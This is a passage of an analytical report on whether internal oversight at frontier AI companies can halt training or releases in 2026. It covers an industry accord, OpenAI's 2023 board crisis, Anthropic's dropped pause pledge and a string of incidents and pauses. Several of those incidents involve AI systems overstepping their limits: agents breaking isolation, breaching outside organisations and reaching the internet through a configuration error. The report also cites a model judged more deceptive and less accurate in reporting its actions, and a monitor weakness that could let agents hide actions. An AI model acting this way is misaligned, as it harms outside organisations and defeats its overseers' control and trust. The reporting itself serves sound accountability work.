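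The companies had four weeks from the December meeting to form a team and hire an auditor. The minimum standards are due a month later, so an auditor who starts on 1 January will have only the company's existing framework to check against. The committee may hold its first meeting on the day the standards take effect, with little to review. A new team of five could finish about one audit of the company's hacking tests in January, based on the sample plan by Gomez and colleagues.

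A company may also be able to meet the third requirement with work it has already commissioned. OpenAI said its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's reading is fair, because the accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator". But none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Anthropic could similarly point to Accenture, with which it also does other business.

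The word "independent" is equally vague when applied to directors. At OpenAI, the existing Safety and Security Committee is the obvious candidate. Meta will have to find directors willing to challenge Mark Zuckerberg, who can replace them because he controls a majority of shareholder votes. The accord makes the committee responsible for ensuring that managers fix the problems auditors find, but it does not specify what directors should do if managers refuse.

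According to the National Law Review, the accord also has no penalties, no agency to supervise it, no required qualifications or method for auditors, and no duty to publish what they find. The public may have to take a company's word that it met any of the accord's deadlines. The commitments also vary in strength. According to CNA, the companies "agreed" to form the team and hire the auditor but "will aim" to have the committee meet.

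A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might face the kind of suit California has brought against OpenAI, although a company can reduce that risk by claiming very little.

The accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. On 4 October, Trump announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due by 1 February 2027, the day after the last of the companies' deadlines.

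## Can internal oversight stop a training run or a release?

The accord calls for board committees, which will begin work after a year in which AI companies paused training or withheld a model several times. Outsiders know little about what any board committee, risk officer or auditor contributed to those decisions. The best-known case of directors using their full legal power against an executive happened before that year and went badly for the directors.

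### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The four needed no one else's consent, because the nonprofit controlled the company and investors had no vote. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Much of their information came from other executives. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman, based largely on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. No public evidence indicates that the board had internal auditors who could check such claims, so the directors had to decide which executives to believe.

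Safety was part of the dispute, though perhaps not the cause of the dismissal. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, former directors testified that they had raised concerns about the company's safety processes, according to Courthouse News. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert witness for Musk said a board could not accept such conduct. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review.

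The dismissal failed because people without a vote on it could leave OpenAI with hardly any staff. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four gave up their seats.

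A committee that holds back a model is taking a much smaller step than replacing the chief executive, so employees have less reason to revolt. But if the delay were long enough to threaten the value of employees' shares, the committee could face similar pressure.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A rule written in advance might spare directors that kind of confrontation. Anthropic adopted such a rule in 2023, when its first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

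Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also doubted that any company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks in place of the pledge.

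Critics replied that the pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold under competition, and that a company in a close race can nearly always say it has no significant lead. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed limits, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

The change also weakens the position of anyone inside Anthropic who wants to stop a training run or a release. Under the old rule, the Responsible Scaling Officer could point to a threshold the model had crossed and a safeguard that was missing. Now the officer may also have to persuade colleagues about how far ahead of its competitors the company is. Still, if Anthropic would have broken its earlier promise under pressure, that promise would have protected nobody and might have misled governments that relied on it.

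What the Long-Term Benefit Trust advised about the change, and whether any director objected, is not public.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence from the company's reports and press coverage. From 12 May, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages. A team at OpenAI noticed this that month but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, the company's responders connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The attack began the following weekend.

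OpenAI had software that monitored its models' reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. Its safety staff was also changing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack, and the Financial Times dated the disputed break-up of the Preparedness team to the same month.

Hugging Face, the victim, raised the alarm by disclosing the break-in on 16 July, according to a letter to OpenAI published by Rep. Casar's office. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July, ten weeks after the agents first messaged one another.

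After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic announced three such incidents on 30 July. The Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the evaluations dated back to April, so the public may have waited more than three months to hear of the earliest incident. Meta's models also got into another organisation's systems. Not For Private Gain attributes the breaches at both companies to models accidentally left without the intended isolation.

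An internal control worked better in September. On the 20th, a research model in training at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI says its monitor, another AI model that watches the one in training, detected this. The company disclosed the incident within about a week. OpenAI had greatly extended its monitoring since July, which probably explains much of the difference.

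OpenAI has also reviewed its agents' earlier activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California's lawsuit refers to 80 incidents, ITPro reports. The two figures may count different things, since one incident can affect several organisations. On either count, routine checks seem to have missed a lot. No company has publicly credited a board committee, a chief risk officer or an internal auditor with finding any of these incidents.

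### The halts that followed

OpenAI stopped or held back work several times between July and September, and Anthropic did so at least twice.

| Halt | What came before it | Main gap in the public record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack and test results for a new model, Astra | Who ordered the halt and who approved the restart |
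| OpenAI stops training its most capable models for 11 days | A research model's access to the internet | Whether any board committee took part |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests and researchers' concerns | Whether executives had wanted to release it |
| Anthropic pauses some training environments for several weeks | Its models' breaches of outside systems | Who could have refused |
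| Anthropic delays the first stage of training for new models by six weeks | A choice unrelated to incidents, by its own account | What the delay cost |

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in August. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it had paused work in which its models could run code or use tools with internet access. Then, on the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. A model at the Critical level can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

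OpenAI's pause of some work on its Astra model is the best case for a written threshold. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, even though the model had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

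The framework gave less guidance on restarting. It did not describe the safeguards a Critical model would need, because OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. The company wrote new requirements during the pause and then decided it had met them. It restarted its largest run on 28 August and confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI did both without updating the framework.

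The two posts that explain these decisions, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), do not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. Both use "we" throughout, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's leadership ever rejected the group's advice.

The duty to stop is also hard to enforce from outside. The campaign Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with the company's newer Frontier Governance Framework and found that only the former includes the commitment to halt development at the Critical level. If that is right, OpenAI could abandon the commitment without violating the Frontier Governance Framework, which is the document that exposes it to fines in California.

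In September the company stopped more work, but for a shorter time. The incident on the 20th led it to halt training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

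On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised security concerns about it. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and accurately reporting what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The Wall Street Journal found that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, according to Bell's *OpenAI fires researchers who 'mishandled sensitive information'*. In mid-November OpenAI was still citing the model as one it had held back.

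That decision is encouraging because the tests came before any release, and the model persisted with difficult tasks better than earlier ones did, an ability customers want. Jain explained the decision to the public, but that does not show she had the power to make it. If she recommended withholding the model and executives readily agreed, the case does not show whether she could have stopped a release they wanted.

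Anthropic's halts are harder to assess. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic described stopping its outside cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks. The company said the delay was unrelated to safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If so, Anthropic delayed a costly stage of development some months after dropping its pledge to pause, which suggests that a company can slow down without a binding promise to do so. But Anthropic could also have decided against the delay without outsiders knowing.

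### Stopping for a minute and stopping for a month

OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a run quickly. Under rules it published in August, a serious alert goes to its safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This resembles the authority sailors have to stop work on a carrier's deck, although OpenAI's post does not include the Navy's promise to protect people who do so by honest mistake.

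In November OpenAI described another system, Control Room, which can cut off a model within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The monitoring model can give the order itself. If Control Room fails, OpenAI's most advanced research models stop working until it is repaired. This protects against an accident that unfolds too quickly for people to meet about it.

A duty engineer can reasonably stop a run for an hour, but if a model stays switched off for a month, someone much more senior has to defend the decision to investors and customers, because revenue and competitors' progress matter more with each week. OpenAI's proposed answer is to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It made the proposal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Ideally, each document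 would amount to a safety case, which is a detailed, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable.

Under that rule, the people who want to continue would have to justify doing so, as the *Columbia* investigators wanted at NASA. The rule's strength will depend on who approves the documents, because an approver who reports to the head of research will find it harder to refuse than one who reports to the board.

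### What OpenAI's board committee is known to have done

The best evidence of a board committee delaying a model comes from the Musk trial in May 2026. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review. He said management had not pushed back.

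These delays came before the July attack, so OpenAI's committee did not need a public scandal to act. But Kolter's testimony leaves out details that would show how much power the committee has, such as how long the delays lasted. Waiting two days to finish a test would do OpenAI little harm, but waiting two months could lose it customers. The lack of resistance may mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they strongly opposed.

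OpenAI's published descriptions of the committee's power mostly concern releases. When OpenAI made it an independent board committee in 2024, it gave the committee authority to delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved. The right of approval in OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware could also cover a training run, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. This uncertainty matters more since the Hugging Face attack, which came from models under evaluation and which no power over releases would have stopped.

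The committee's role in the July attack is also unknown. After the attack, OpenAI said that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident (Fortune, 2026). Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about the warnings of May, June and early July, or whether it approved the restart in August. By November, OpenAI was saying that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. This wording leaves open how many decisions, if any, are reviewed and how thoroughly.

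Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, although all its members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", which leaves out its power to stop a release. Paul Christiano has since become the second Foundation director, after Kolter, who does not sit on the company's board. He can attend that board's meetings but not vote at them, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

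Employees have tried to get the board to act. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had written to directors and the company's safety committees about their concerns, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. They asked OpenAI to suspend work on models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising concerns and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle. The directors may have investigated the request and had good reasons to refuse it, but they have not published an answer.

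### Did the companies stop willingly?

The companies can fairly claim that they stopped even when it set back their work. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, nearly a quarter of the usual 110 days between major models. It held back its largest run for longer and gave up a planned release. It also estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other developers were applying comparable standards. Anthropic had made a similar complaint when it dropped its pledge.

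A less favourable reading is that executives stopped when they had little choice. OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue in June and resumed it in July, and the company's longest halts came after another company had reported the attack. By then, another breach could have harmed OpenAI far more than a pause. The halts may also have been less of a sacrifice than they appear. Earlier in September, OpenAI had been so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A training pause could free some computing power for customers, although OpenAI has not said that it used the pause in this way.

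Companies sometimes stop without an incident to prompt them. Kolter's committee had delayed models before July, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. But there is no public case of a board committee, risk officer or auditor at a frontier developer halting a training run that the chief executive wanted to continue. By September, Altman was himself discussing a voluntary slowdown with his staff, so the later halts at OpenAI do not show whether anyone there could overrule him.

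A few records would settle much of this. The most useful would show disagreement: what management had proposed before each of the committee's two formal requests, how long the delays lasted, and whether the Safety Advisory Group ever recommended a halt that executives rejected. Dated briefings would show whether directors knew about the warnings before the attack. Release schedules from before each pause would give a better idea of what the company gave up than its own description does. Records of when OpenAI wrote its conditions for restarting would also help, because conditions written after the results are known can be adjusted to fit them. The equivalent records at Anthropic would be the Responsible Scaling Officer's advice and whatever the company told its trustees.

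Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish several of these documents, including the one that defines the committee's authority, in the annual public report required by its agreements with the attorneys general. Members of Congress have separately complained that OpenAI did not release the logs of the Hugging Face attack. California may be able to obtain internal records through its lawsuit, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If OpenAI settles first, as Boeing's directors did, many of those records could remain private.
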